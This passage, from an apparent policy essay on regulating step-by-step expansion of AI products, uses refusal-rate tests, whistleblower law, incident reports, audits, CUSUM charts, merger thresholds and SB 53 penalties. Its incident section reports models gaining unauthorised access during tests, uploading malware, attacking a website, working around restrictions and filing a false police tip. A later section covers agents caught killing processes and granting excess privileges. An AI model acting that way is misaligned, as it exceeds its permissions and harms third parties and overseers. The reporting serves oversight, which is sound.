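Dai and colleagues concluded that refusals on abortion had probably increased. They noted that Texas was passing a bill on abortion medication that week, but had no evidence that the bill caused the increase. The repeated tests also show how a single test can mislead. If a model refuses a page 75 percent of the time, two successive tests will give different results 37.5 percent of the time (2 × 0.75 × 0.25), even if the developer has changed nothing.

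AI Watchman counts only explicit refusals, so a model could withhold more information while its measured refusal rate fell. When Dai and colleagues asked DeepSeek to repeat a text about Taiwan, it instead produced one calling Taiwan an "inalienable part of China", which would not count as a refusal. GPT-5 often offers a summary or leaves parts out. AI Watchman also only approximates what ChatGPT's users see, because it queries the models through OpenAI's API. Nothing suggests that OpenAI or DeepSeek treated these requests differently, but a firm that can recognise its testers can deceive them, as Uber did with Greyball.

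Cost limits this method too. Dai and colleagues estimate that weekly tests of three models would cost between $11,180 and $14,300 a year in fees, and that repeating the tests enough to measure random variation could cost a hundred times as much. A watchdog with a small budget could retest only the pages whose results had changed, along with a few controls.

### Insiders

An employee can reveal who ordered a practice, what managers knew at the time and which alternatives they rejected. Employees also know about practices that testing a product would not reveal. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and that they risked losing equity they had already earned if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had refused to sign, was among those who spoke publicly.

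Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised and said he had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents that contained the relevant powers and bore his signature. OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the agreements. The documents were stronger evidence than anyone's recollection, so a regulator interviewing a whistleblower should ask early which records exist and who else has copies. The agreements also help explain why such evidence is scarce, since they discouraged the people who knew most from talking.

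Two laws now give some AI staff specific protection against retaliation.

| Law | Who has protection | What they can report | Whom they can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees of frontier developers who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law's transparency rules | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the firm with authority over the employee or the problem |
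| The EU's Whistleblower Directive, which has covered the AI Act since August 2026 | Workers, including contractors and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act, data protection law and some other EU laws | The firm or a public authority, and in some circumstances the public |

SB 53 also requires large developers to give these employees an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates on what they report. The EU's AI Office opened its own confidential channel in November 2025.

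Neither law is well suited to incremental expansion. If an engineer at the email firm found that it began training on stored messages before it changed its policy, the EU directive would protect a report to a data protection authority. SB 53 would not cover this engineer, though California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report suspected violations of any law. If the engineer instead complained that five lawful updates had added up to something users would never have accepted, the engineer may have no protection under either law, because the updates are neither a breach nor a catastrophic danger.

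Insiders can also be wrong. An engineer may see one team's plan without knowing that managers rejected it, and someone who left after a dispute may share documents selectively. A regulator can use a disclosure to decide what to demand from the firm, then check the account against complete records.

### Incident reports

A firm can search its own records for things that went wrong, tell the people affected and publish the results. Anthropic did this several times in 2026. On 30 July it disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during pre-release cybersecurity tests. It had reviewed more than 141,000 test records and blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner that had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

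Anthropic later extended its search to 481 million transcripts. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four incidents occurred in evaluations built by the same partner. One model uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public collection of Python code, and another attacked a real company's website in four runs. Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected.

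On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. It reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

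In one of these cases, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect the submission and report it to the police, who called the delay "unacceptable", according to October reports in Fortune and The Business Times.

That figure combines the time Anthropic took to notice the tip with the time it took to tell anyone. The first delay calls for better monitoring and the second for a reporting deadline. A regulator should therefore ask for four dates in every incident report: when the action happened, when the firm noticed it, when it told the people affected, and when it told the authorities.

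Legal deadlines usually cover only the part of the delay after the developer discovers the incident. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. The false tip probably would not qualify as a critical safety incident anyway, because the law's definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks.

Incident reports are also hard to compare across firms. Each firm decides which records to search and what counts as an incident, so a firm that searches thoroughly may look worse than one that barely searches. Before concluding that a firm that reports few incidents is safe, a regulator should find out how many records the firm searched and how.

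### Supervision

A supervisor can choose a group of firms, question them over months, tell them what it expects and check whether they comply, all without waiting for a leak or an incident. In 2025 the ICO set up such a programme for developers of foundation models, the large models on which many AI products run. Stan reported that the ICO chose 11 firms based on the risk that they would break the rules, their share of the UK market and their use of higher-risk training data.

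*Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the ICO asked developers to identify a lawful basis for training on personal data, explain the processing clearly, let people exercise their rights, and show that their safeguards materially reduced risk.

On 8 October 2026 the ICO announced that ten of the firms had "made, or committed to make" changes, so the total includes promises as well as finished work. Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* gives an example of each. Anthropic had updated its privacy policy for people who don't use its products, and now explains the separate purposes for which it processes personal data in developing a model. Apple had said it would add details of its training purposes, safety measures and filters to its privacy documents and its legitimate interests assessment, in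 which a firm justifies using personal data without consent.

Outsiders can check Anthropic's change by comparing two versions of a public page. Parts of Apple's change will be harder to check, because firms seldom publish legitimate interests assessments. The ICO says it is monitoring the commitments. Its monitoring would be easier to judge if it published a list of each firm's commitments, with deadlines, and marked which ones it has tested.

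The changes covered transparency, people's rights and the assessment of safeguards. They may help people object to the use of their data, but a clearer explanation doesn't by itself reduce what a firm collects. The ICO has sometimes gone further. Its *We're influencing change to AI products and services* (2026), which covers its work with Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta, lists stopping data processing until organisations can meet their legal obligations.

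Elon Musk's xAI was the eleventh firm. On 3 February 2026 the ICO (2026) opened formal investigations into xAI and X over personal data and the Grok chatbot, after reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of others, including children, without consent. The ICO paused its supervision of xAI, and its investigation of the firm was still under way in October. An investigation can lead to penalties, but while it continues, xAI might not answer the questions that the ICO was asking every other developer.

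Supervisors also learn of some problems from other sources. According to DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026), the ICO questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about agents after reports that some had bypassed protections and reached outside systems. The ICO had apparently not learned of this before the reports, despite scrutinising the developers for two years. This is partly because its programme dealt mainly with training data, and supervisors tend to find problems in the areas they choose to examine.

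### Required assessments

The FTC's 2012 order against Facebook required the company to have an outside professional assess its privacy programme every two years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, whose report for the two years to 11 February 2017 concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were effective enough to provide "reasonable assurance" that they protected users' information.

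The Cambridge Analytica affair first came to light during those two years. PwC's conclusion was still possible because of how such an assessment works:

1. The company's managers describe the privacy programme and list its controls.
2. They state in writing that these controls are effective.
3. The assessor examines evidence on whether the listed controls operated, which can include interviews with staff, documents and samples.
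4. The assessor gives an opinion on the managers' statement and sends it to the FTC.

Everyone involved can follow these steps honestly and still miss the main risk. An assessor working from the company's list can find a control that has failed, but may not notice that an important one is missing. An assessor could confirm that Facebook had rules for developers and a team to enforce them without learning whether developers obeyed the rules.

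Facebook did not tell the FTC about the Cambridge Analytica data in 2015. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, told the US Senate in April 2018 that the company had considered the case closed after Cambridge Analytica said it had deleted the data. PwC relied partly on statements from Facebook, and the FTC relied on PwC. None of the three had independently established that the data was gone.

The New York Times reported in November 2018 that PwC did find at least one weakness. In its first assessment, in 2013, PwC examined Facebook's data-sharing partnerships with Microsoft and the maker of BlackBerry phones and found only "limited evidence" that Facebook had checked whether these partners followed its rules on data. PwC still judged the programme effective overall, and the FTC removed the finding from the version it published. A regulator that reads only an assessor's overall opinion can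 miss such a warning even when it has the full report.

Under the FTC's 2019 order, assessors must now gather facts, take samples and run tests themselves, and can't rely primarily on management's statements. The FTC can also approve or remove the assessor. In 2023 the FTC said that the new assessor had found gaps and weaknesses in Facebook's programme that posed substantial risks to the public. Meta called the FTC's action a political stunt.

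The contrast doesn't prove that the new rules made the difference, because the assessor and the privacy programme had also changed. But it is what one would expect if assessors find more when they collect their own evidence. A regulator reviewing any assessment of an AI firm can ask whether each finding rests on a test the assessor ran, a record the assessor inspected, or only a manager's statement. For the email assistant, an assessor should send test messages and check whether they appear in the training data, because a manager who says the firm excludes private mail may be repeating what another team has said.

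## Deciding when small steps add up to a large one

If the rules only require assessors to review one update at a time, an assessor can check every claim a firm makes about an update and still let the product expand too far. A regulator can guard against this by scoring each change and keeping a running total.

Suppose ten reviewers compare each release of the email assistant with the one before it. Each scores the change from 0 (no real change) to 5 (practically a new product), in half points, and the regulator averages the scores. A release that averages above 3 gets a full review. The firm makes the five updates already described, then a sixth that lets the assistant edit files in the user's other apps.

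| Release | Score | Total since launch | CUSUM (explained below) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Drafts replies | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 2. Sends a reply after approval | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 3. Trains on stored messages | 1.5 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 4. Sends replies without approval | 0.9 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| 5. Pays bills | 1.1 | 5.5 | 3.0 |
| 6. Edits files in other apps | 1.4 | 6.9 | 3.9 |

No single release scores high enough to trigger a review, but together the releases total 6.9, more than twice the threshold for a single release. A limit of 5 on the total since launch would require a review at the fifth release, before the assistant starts paying bills.

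Lowering the limit for single releases would catch more of them, but a firm could stay just under any such limit with each release, and the total could still grow indefinitely. A limit measured from the baseline caps what the firm can add without a review, however many releases it makes.

The total may be too low. Automatic sending scores only 0.9 because the reviewers compared it with a version in which users already approved nearly every draft. So once the total approaches the limit, the reviewers should score the current version directly against the record of the launch version.

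### The cumulative sum chart

Factories have a similar problem when a machine drifts slightly out of adjustment and each part it makes still passes inspection. In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page proposed a solution, the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart. Its formula is

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

Here x(t) is the score of release t, k is an allowance subtracted at each release, and S starts at zero. The "max" keeps S from falling below zero in a quiet period, because a negative total would offset later changes.

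With k = 0.5 and an alarm above 2.5, the first release of the email assistant raises S from 0 to 0.7, and the second adds 0.3. S reaches 3.0 at the fifth release, so the CUSUM triggers its alarm at the same release as the baseline limit.

The firm can keep S at zero by taking steps smaller than the allowance. If every release scores 0.45, S never rises, but the total since launch still passes 5 at the twelfth release (12 × 0.45 = 5.4). The firm could also divide the original six updates into 16 releases that score about 0.43 each, and the CUSUM would stay at zero while the total reached 6.9. Alternatively, it could make the original updates but wait for S to fall between them. S is 2.4 after the fourth original update, and five trivial updates that score zero would bring it back to zero, although the assistant would still be sending mail without approval.

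The allowance makes more sense for measurements that vary by chance. Suppose a regulator sends the assistant the same set of forbidden payment requests every week. At launch, the assistant refuses 90 percent of them on average, with a standard deviation (the typical variation from week to week) of 2 percentage points. An unannounced change then lowers the average to 88 percent. A single result of 88 percent is within the usual weekly variation. A conventional three-sigma chart flags only results more than three standard deviations from the baseline average, which here means below 84 percent or above 96 percent.

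To use a CUSUM, the regulator first converts each result into standard deviations from the baseline average, as *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* explains. Here, x(t) measures how far this week's result is from the baseline, not how much it has changed since last week. A result of 88 gives x = 1, so S rises by half a point in an average week and reaches 5 after about ten weeks. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting k to half the shift the regulator wants to catch. Among charts with the same rate of false alarms, this detects a shift of that size with the shortest average delay.

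Statisticians compare charts by their average run length, the average number of results before an alarm. It should be long when nothing has changed, because every alarm is then false, and short after a real change. The table gives standard textbook values for charts that detect both rises and falls, with k = 0.5 for the CUSUM.

| Real change, in standard deviations | Three-sigma chart | CUSUM, alarm above 4 | CUSUM, alarm above 5 |
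|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 370 | 168 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 27 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 8.4 | 10.4 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

The figure of 370 follows from a 0.27 percent chance that any one result falls outside the limits by chance, as SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* explains. With weekly tests, the CUSUM with an alarm at 5 catches the drop in refusals after about ten weeks, compared with 44 for the three-sigma chart, and gives fewer false alarms. Lowering its alarm to 4 saves about two weeks but makes false alarms nearly three times as common. A regulator that tracks 100 measures every week would then have to investigate about 31 false alarms a year instead of 11. The three-sigma chart catches a sudden large change slightly sooner, so running both can be worth some extra false alarms.

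These values assume that the results are independent and that the regulator knows the baseline average and variation exactly. Repeated tests of the same model may not be independent, so a regulator should first run the chart on a period without known changes and count the alarms. It should also keep the original baseline, because an average recalculated from recent weeks would gradually include the drift the regulator is trying to detect.

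The CUSUM suits noisy data, such as the refusal and approval rates that a regulator can measure or request. A simple running total would work badly for these rates because, even if nothing had changed, the sum of 25 standardised results would have about a 16 percent chance of being above 5.

A baseline limit is better for declared permissions because they don't vary by chance. If the firm's documentation lists automatic payments, the assistant can make them, and subtracting an allowance for chance variation would discard part of a real change.

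### Mergers too small to report

American competition authorities have applied a size threshold to individual mergers for half a century. Rival firms once merged quietly and combined their operations before officials found out, which made the mergers hard to undo. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 required firms to give notice before merging, but exempted smaller deals. In 2001 the main threshold rose from $10 million to $50 million, according to the American Economic Association's *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws* (2019). The newly exempt deals were still subject to competition law, but firms no longer had to report them.

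In *Stealth Consolidation*, the economist Thomas Wollmann (2019) used this change as a natural experiment. He compared newly exempt deals with larger ones that firms still had to report, and mergers between competitors with other mergers. Investigations of newly exempt deals fell almost to zero, and mergers between competitors rose sharply among these deals but not among the larger ones. Wollmann concluded that practically all of the increase came from firms responding to weaker scrutiny.

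Truth on the Market's *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* (2019) objects that more mergers between competitors need not mean worse outcomes for customers. Wollmann counted any two firms with the same industry code as competitors, a much wider definition than a court would use. The case for the exemption, as *Stealth Mergers* (2024) explains, is that it saves money and avoids delay if small deals seldom harm competition.

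Wollmann's *How to Get Away with Merger* addresses both problems in the kidney dialysis industry. Patients need treatment several times a week and use clinics near home, so competition is local. Medicare sets most of the prices, so clinics compete mainly on quality. Between 1996 and 2017, about 4,000 clinics changed owners, and firms had to report only about half of these acquisitions. The FTC prevented about 300 of the acquisitions by making the buyer sell the clinics.

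Wollmann's 2020 working paper found that the FTC intervened in nearly 90 percent of reportable acquisitions that would have left a local market highly concentrated, but almost never in exempt ones, even when they created a monopoly. After exempt acquisitions that greatly increased concentration, patients' survival rate fell by 2 percentage points from 86 percent, and their hospitalization rate rose by 4 points from 64 percent. The paper found no such relationship among reportable acquisitions, as one would expect if the FTC was blocking the harmful ones.

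Wollmann estimates that requiring notice of every dialysis merger would have produced about $2.1 billion in benefits and cost the government about $10 million. The model behind these figures leaves out firms' compliance costs, although a short form for small deals could keep those low.

The dialysis study is good evidence that a size threshold can let seriously harmful deals through, but it doesn't show that the harm always took many steps. A clinic might be worth only $3 million to $5 million, and a firm that buys the only rival in town creates a monopoly with one purchase. Congress had based the threshold on the size of the deal, but the harm depended on local market share.

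The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use to measure how concentrated a market is, comes closer to measuring the harm. A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two firms' percentage shares. In a market of ten equal firms, the first purchase adds 200 points (2 × 10 × 10). If the same buyer then acquires a second rival, that adds 400, because the buyer already holds 20 percent of the market, and a third adds 600. Scores for an agent's permissions should likewise depend on what it is already allowed to do, so that permission to pay bills counts for more if the assistant already acts on strangers' emails without approval.

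### Counting acquisitions together

The Justice Department's *Guideline 8*, part of the merger guidelines that it and the FTC issued in 2023, lets the agencies judge a series of acquisitions as a whole. They can examine the buyer's past deals, including ones it didn't complete, and internal documents about its plans. MLex's *US FTC Chairman Ferguson announces 2023 federal merger guidelines will remain* reported that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, later kept the guidelines in force. Guideline 8 sets no threshold at which a series becomes too large, so firms can't aim just below one, but no particular total obliges the agencies to act.

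In September 2023 the FTC sued U.S. Anesthesia Partners (USAP) and Welsh Carson, the investment firm that had created it in 2012. The FTC alleged that they had bought one anaesthesia practice after another to suppress competition in Texas. By its account, USAP eventually owned nearly every large practice in the state, and Texans paid tens of millions of dollars more each year as a result. Because the suit came eleven years after USAP's creation, there were many acquisitions to undo.

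The FTC (2026) announced a settlement in principle with USAP in April, on confidential terms. In May, the court in *Federal Trade Commission v. U.S. Anesthesia Partners Inc. et al* (2026) paused the case until 18 November. Welsh Carson had settled separately and agreed to notify the FTC of specified future acquisitions, so the agency will be able to follow at least some of the firm's later steps as they happen.

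Australia sets numerical thresholds for when firms must report a series of acquisitions. Since 1 January 2026, firms have had to add up their recent acquisitions of businesses that sell the same or substitutable products, according to the ACCC's *About thresholds and exemptions*. If the merging firms have combined Australian revenue of at least A$200 million, they must notify the ACCC once acquisitions over three years bring in A$50 million of revenue. For buyers with at least A$500 million in revenue, the threshold is A$10 million.

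This is close to a baseline limit, but the baseline moves. Suppose a buyer below the A$500 million mark acquires a business with A$12 million in revenue once a year. Even if four purchases fall within the three years, they total only A$48 million. After ten years the buyer has acquired A$120 million of revenue without reaching the limit. Acquisitions of businesses with less than A$2 million in revenue don't count, so a buyer could make any number of them. These exclusions spare firms reporting trivial or very old deals, but they leave the same gaps as the CUSUM's allowance, which let the email firm expand by tiny steps or by waiting.

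The rules also exclude from the total most acquisitions that the buyer has already notified to the ACCC. A regulator of AI products should count changes it has already approved, because an approved permission can still make the next one more dangerous.

### A hip implant with 95 ancestors

The FTC missed many small mergers because nobody had to report them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), by contrast, has cleared medical devices step by step, reviewing an application each time. Under the 510(k) procedure, a manufacturer can sell a new device if it shows "substantial equivalence" to one the FDA has already cleared. The older device may have been cleared the same way.

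*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces the ancestry of one such device, DePuy's ASR XL hip implant, through 95 different devices. In this implant, a metal ball turns inside a metal cup. The paper notes that many of the devices used for such comparisons had never been assessed for safety and effectiveness, and that doctors had stopped using some because of poor results. DePuy recalled the ASR XL in 2010 after British data showed that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years.

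Suppose a regulator treats a new implant as equivalent to its predecessor if it fails at most 10 percent more often. If the first implant fails in 2 percent of patients, the second may fail in 2.2 percent, which is hard to tell from 2 percent in a small trial. After ten such steps, the failure rate could be 5.2 percent (2 × 1.1^10), even though every comparison met the standard.

The hip implant's history doesn't prove that small steps added up to a large one, because the 95 devices in its family tree were on different branches and weren't successive steps. The study by Ardaugh and colleagues does show that an authority can examine each new device and still never check whether the design is safe. It can't show how often the procedure lets a dangerous device through, because they chose an implant that was already known to be a failure.

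The poor record of some ancestors also shows that comparing a new version with the first is only useful as a limit if someone has tested the first version. If the email assistant had been unsafe at launch, a later version could stay well within the limit of 5 and be just as unsafe.

In 2016 the FDA began requiring this type of hip to go through premarket approval, a stricter procedure that examines the device itself. Even this doesn't guarantee good evidence, and UCSF (2013) quotes Redberg's warning that premarket approval doesn't always involve randomised trials. Some of the evidence on metal hips came only after they had failed, including later FDA research that measured the wear on the implants.

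### Are the scores good enough?

Another group of reviewers might have scored the email assistant differently, for example by giving automatic sending a 2 instead of 0.9. A regulator can test how much this matters by changing the scores and recalculating the total. The total would pass 5 at the sixth release if every score were 20 percent lower, and at the fourth if every score were 20 percent higher. Even if every score doubled, the largest release would score exactly 3, which is still within the limit for single releases, while the total would be 13.8. These changes affect the date of the review, but in every case tested, each release stays within the single-release limit and the total exceeds the baseline limit.

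The result would be less certain if the total were 5.1. A regulator should therefore use the total to decide when to look closely, never as proof that a firm has gone too far. Reviewers should also rescore some old releases without seeing their earlier scores, since a large disagreement would mean the scale needs clearer definitions.

Adding unlike changes together is harder to defend. Training on private letters and paying bills affect people in different ways, and there is no set rate for converting one into the other. The Australian rules avoid part of this problem by adding only acquisitions of similar businesses. A regulator could likewise keep separate totals for data practices and permissions. In the example, the data total would be 1.5, from training, and the permissions total would be 5.4, from the other five updates. The permissions total would pass 5 at the sixth release instead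 of the fifth.

Narrower categories would make cumulative changes harder to catch. If sending, payments and access to other apps each had its own total, the totals would be 2.9, 1.1 and 1.4, and none would trigger a review. A regulator that divides the total also has to lower the limit for each category.

Adding up the steps also misses the risk from combinations, such as the one that made prompt injection so dangerous for the email assistant's users. The regulator should list combinations that require a review regardless of the total. One rule could cover any agent that reads messages from strangers and can send messages without approval. It would have stopped the email firm at the fourth release, one release before the baseline limit would have.

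The merger evidence suggests that many firms would also aim just below any limit they know about. A later study, Wollmann's *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*, found that after the 2001 change, deals with undisclosed prices rose by nearly 50 percent relative to those with published prices. Lawyers had been warning clients that publicity could draw the authorities' attention to exempt deals. US law forbids firms to structure a merger to avoid reporting it, with penalties that can exceed $42,000 a day, but officials can enforce that ban only if they learn of the merger.

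Staying just under a limit is less worrying when the limit applies to total change from a baseline. A firm that keeps each release at 2.9 can expand indefinitely under a limit of 3 per release, but if the total is also limited to 5, it has to stop expanding or face a review once it reaches 4.9. The firm could still argue its scores down, so it shouldn't set them. The regulator can also review releases at random, whatever their score. If it reviews one in ten, a firm that makes twelve small releases has about a 72 percent chance of at least one review (1 − 0.9¹²).

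A firm could also reset its total by retiring a product and launching a similar one under another name. OpenAI, for example, has offered agents through several products since Operator, and a total that restarted with each launch would have missed most of the expansion. When a new product takes over an old one's users or tasks, the regulator should keep measuring from the old product's baseline.

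## Judging an expansion and choosing a response

When the email assistant's total passes the limit, the regulator knows that the product has changed a great deal, but not whether anyone is worse off. Seven questions help a reviewer decide whether anyone is.

| Question | What to check |
|---|---|
| Was notice clear? | Whether people who have read the notice can explain what changed |
| Was refusal easy? | How many steps refusal takes, whether the setting starts on or off, and what a person loses by refusing |
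| Can the firm undo the change? | Whether it can restore the old setting, and also repair what happened under the new one |
| Who gains? | Benefits and risks to users, the firm and outsiders, listed separately |
| What evidence of safety came first? | The dates of the tests and of the release |
| Who produced the evidence? | Who designed, paid for and graded the tests, and whether outsiders can repeat them |
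| Would people have accepted the whole at once? | How people who have used neither version react to the launch version and the current one side by side |

A regulator can test the last question by describing the email assistant's whole expansion to 500 people chosen at random, and only the latest update to another 500. If 70 percent accept the update but only 30 percent accept the whole expansion, many users probably consented because the firm asked in stages. Both groups should see the current safety evidence. Otherwise, some people may reject the whole expansion because they assume the assistant is as unproven as it was at launch.

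The answers don't combine into a score. If a firm can't undo a change, it needs clear consent and good evidence before making it. If the change is reversible, the firm can collect some of the evidence while people use the product. The email assistant's users can consent to automatic sending for themselves but not for recipients, so the firm also needs evidence that recipients are safe.

### Claude Code's auto mode

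Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, and the case for that decision rests on how people had been using the approval prompts. Anthropic reports that 62 percent of users had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. In its study, auto mode's classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than the paid testers did, and it was as strict at the end of a long session as at the beginning.

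Anthropic also describes mistakes by Claude that auto mode stopped while the company's own staff were using it. In one, Claude tried to end processes across about 2,000 units of running software and had queued deletions that would have disrupted model training. In another, an employee asked for read-only access to billing, but Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control. A person clicking through prompts by habit could easily have approved either action. Simon Willison, a developer who has long warned about the security of coding agents, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval, but he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results.

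The case against the change is that it applied to people who had never asked for it, including some who read every approval prompt. In March Anthropic had called approval of each action "a safe default". In August it gave individual subscribers a week's notice that this default would end, but kept auto mode optional at first for Enterprise customers to give their administrators time to review it. Anthropic's documentation still recommends manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code, and a new user may well be dealing with both.

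The evidence for the change also came from Anthropic or firms it had hired, and an outside test was less favourable. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on tasks that deliberately left the limits of Claude's authority unclear. It missed 81 percent of the actions it should have blocked. They attribute the gap between this and Anthropic's 17 percent to a different workload, and they ran the test before Anthropic strengthened the classifier. The test shows where auto mode was weak in April, but not how often it fails in ordinary use.

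Users also gain from the change. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans completed about 25 percent more code changes, although early adopters may already have been more productive. Users can return to manual approval with a keyboard shortcut, but doing so doesn't restore anything Claude has already deleted, such as a database.

On this evidence, auto mode was a justified default for most Claude Code users. The realistic alternative was a prompt that people had largely stopped reading, and ordering Anthropic to restore it for everyone would probably let more dangerous commands through. The evidence is weaker for the minority who did read the prompts, because Anthropic compared auto mode with testers as a group, not with its most careful users. A proportionate response would be to require Anthropic to show each affected user both modes, with neither preselected,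 and to have an independent group repeat the study.

The extension in late October, when auto mode became the default in most Claude apps, is harder to defend. The data Anthropic published in August came only from Claude Code. Programmers can test an agent's work and compare it with earlier versions, but Anthropic had noted in February that checking the work may take much more effort in law, medicine or finance. A good record in coding is a reason to try auto mode elsewhere, but each new kind of work needs its own evidence before the default changes.

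### The same questions about training data

Anthropic's August 2025 change to its consumer terms is a useful comparison because the same firm made the auto mode change. The terms change was better for users in one respect. Existing users had to make a selection, although the training switch was already on, whereas auto mode simply started for people who had no saved preference.

The other answers are worse. A user can switch training off, but this doesn't remove old chats from a model that has already learned from them. Auto mode protects the person whose setting changes, whereas a user who shares chats may help to improve Claude but would get the improved model even after refusing. Anthropic therefore can't assume that people who left the switch on thought the exchange was worthwhile. There is also no equivalent of the tester study, in which the new arrangement protected people better than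 the old one. Anthropic justified the change mainly by saying that users could choose, so the design of the choice matters more than it does for auto mode.

A default can therefore be acceptable for auto mode, because the firm can measure whether it protects people, but training on private conversations needs users' active consent. A regulator could reasonably require Anthropic to ask users again with no answer preselected, and to justify keeping chats for five years.

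FTC staff have pointed out that users may have little recourse when a firm changes its data terms, because switching to another service can be difficult. Announcing the change openly, as Anthropic did, does not make switching easier.

### What remedies have achieved

The obvious remedy for a new use of data is to ask people for consent again, but a firm can write the request to get the answer it wants, as Google's testing for Narnia 2.0 showed. A regulator that orders a new request should also require the firm to test whether people understand it and to report how many accept.

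Rollback works best for a setting or a model that the firm can replace in hours. OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days. Rollback works less well for training data. In August 2024, after Ireland's data protection authority went to court, X agreed to stop using certain posts by Europeans to train Grok, and it made the commitment permanent in September. The commitment covered posts from 7 May to 1 August that year, but did not settle what should happen to anything Grok had already learned from them.

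The FTC has sometimes ordered firms to delete models as well as data. Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever and used customers' photos to develop face recognition technology, which it sold to businesses. The FTC alleged that the company had misled customers about face recognition and the deletion of their photos. Under a 2021 order, Everalbum had to delete the face recognition models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos or videos. Such an order takes away a benefit that a firm might keep after paying a fine. But the company, by then called Paravision, said it had already released a newer model that didn't use Ever customers' data, so the loss may have been small.

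Deleting a large language model would be expensive and might affect millions of users who had no part in the breach. A regulator may therefore hesitate to order deletion, and the firm can expect this. With records of which data went into which model, the regulator could issue a narrower order, such as a ban on using the data again and a deadline for retiring the affected model.

Long-running orders mainly make later violations more expensive. The FTC usually can't fine a firm for a first deceptive practice, but it can seek penalties if the firm later breaks an order. Twitter came under a 20-year order in 2011. Despite the order, from 2013 to 2019 it asked people for phone numbers and email addresses to secure their accounts, then also used them to target advertising. Because this broke the order, the government could seek a penalty, and Twitter paid $150 million in 2022.

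### The size of SB 53's fines

Under California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), a large developer can face a penalty for breaking its own safety framework, making certain false statements about it or failing to report an incident. Only the state attorney general can sue. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and can't exceed $1 million.

The maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue even for a developer just above the law's $500 million revenue threshold. Gallagher compares the penalty with Anthropic's revenue, which was approaching an annual rate of $20 billion in early 2026. At that rate, Anthropic took in $1 million about every 26 minutes, and its revenue has grown since.

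California's governor vetoed a tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, SB 1047 capped penalties at 10 percent of the cost of computing for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. If that computing cost $500 million, the maximum would have been $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for a later one. A penalty like this grows with the project, so a developer can't treat it as a small fixed cost.

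Several violations could bring several penalties under SB 53, but the law doesn't explain how to count violations. If a developer releases a model in breach of its framework, a court might find one violation, or one for each day the model stays on sale. Even if the penalty is small, the lawsuit could hurt the developer by exposing internal documents or frightening customers.

SB 53 doesn't give California the power it used against Cruise, which was to suspend driverless permits worth far more than the company's fines. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) notes that the law doesn't prohibit a developer from releasing a model that fails its own safety tests. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) adds that it doesn't require a firm to reduce a catastrophic risk found in a product already in use. Both points are correct about the statute,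 but a developer that promises either safeguard in its framework must keep the promise. A cautious developer therefore takes on more legal risk than one that promises little, which discourages firms from promising safeguards.

### Approving planned changes in advance

Remedies come after the expansion. American law on medical devices offers another approach for products that change often. Since December 2022 the FDA has had explicit authority to approve a manufacturer's future changes together with the device itself. Its guidance for devices that use AI, which it finalised in December 2024, asks for three things:

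1. A description of each planned change, such as retraining a model on images from a new kind of scanner.
2. A protocol with the data, tests and performance targets that the manufacturer will use before it releases the change.
3. An assessment of each change's benefits and risks, and of the combined effect of all of them.

The manufacturer can then make these changes without applying again, as long as it follows the plan. A significant change outside the plan still needs a new application.

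Congress also fixed the baseline for comparing later devices. A company that seeks clearance by comparing a later device with this one must use the version the FDA reviewed, not one modified under the plan. This prevents planned changes from adding unreviewed links to a chain like the hip implant's. The scheme is too new for there to be good evidence on whether it protects patients better than the old procedure.

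The email firm could propose a similar plan for automatic sending. Automatic sending might begin only after users had approved 30,000 drafts without a serious mistake, which would make an error rate above one in 10,000 unlikely. The firm could then limit it to people the user already writes to, and restore the approval click if complaints passed a stated level. The plan wouldn't cover paying bills, so the firm would have to ask again before adding that.

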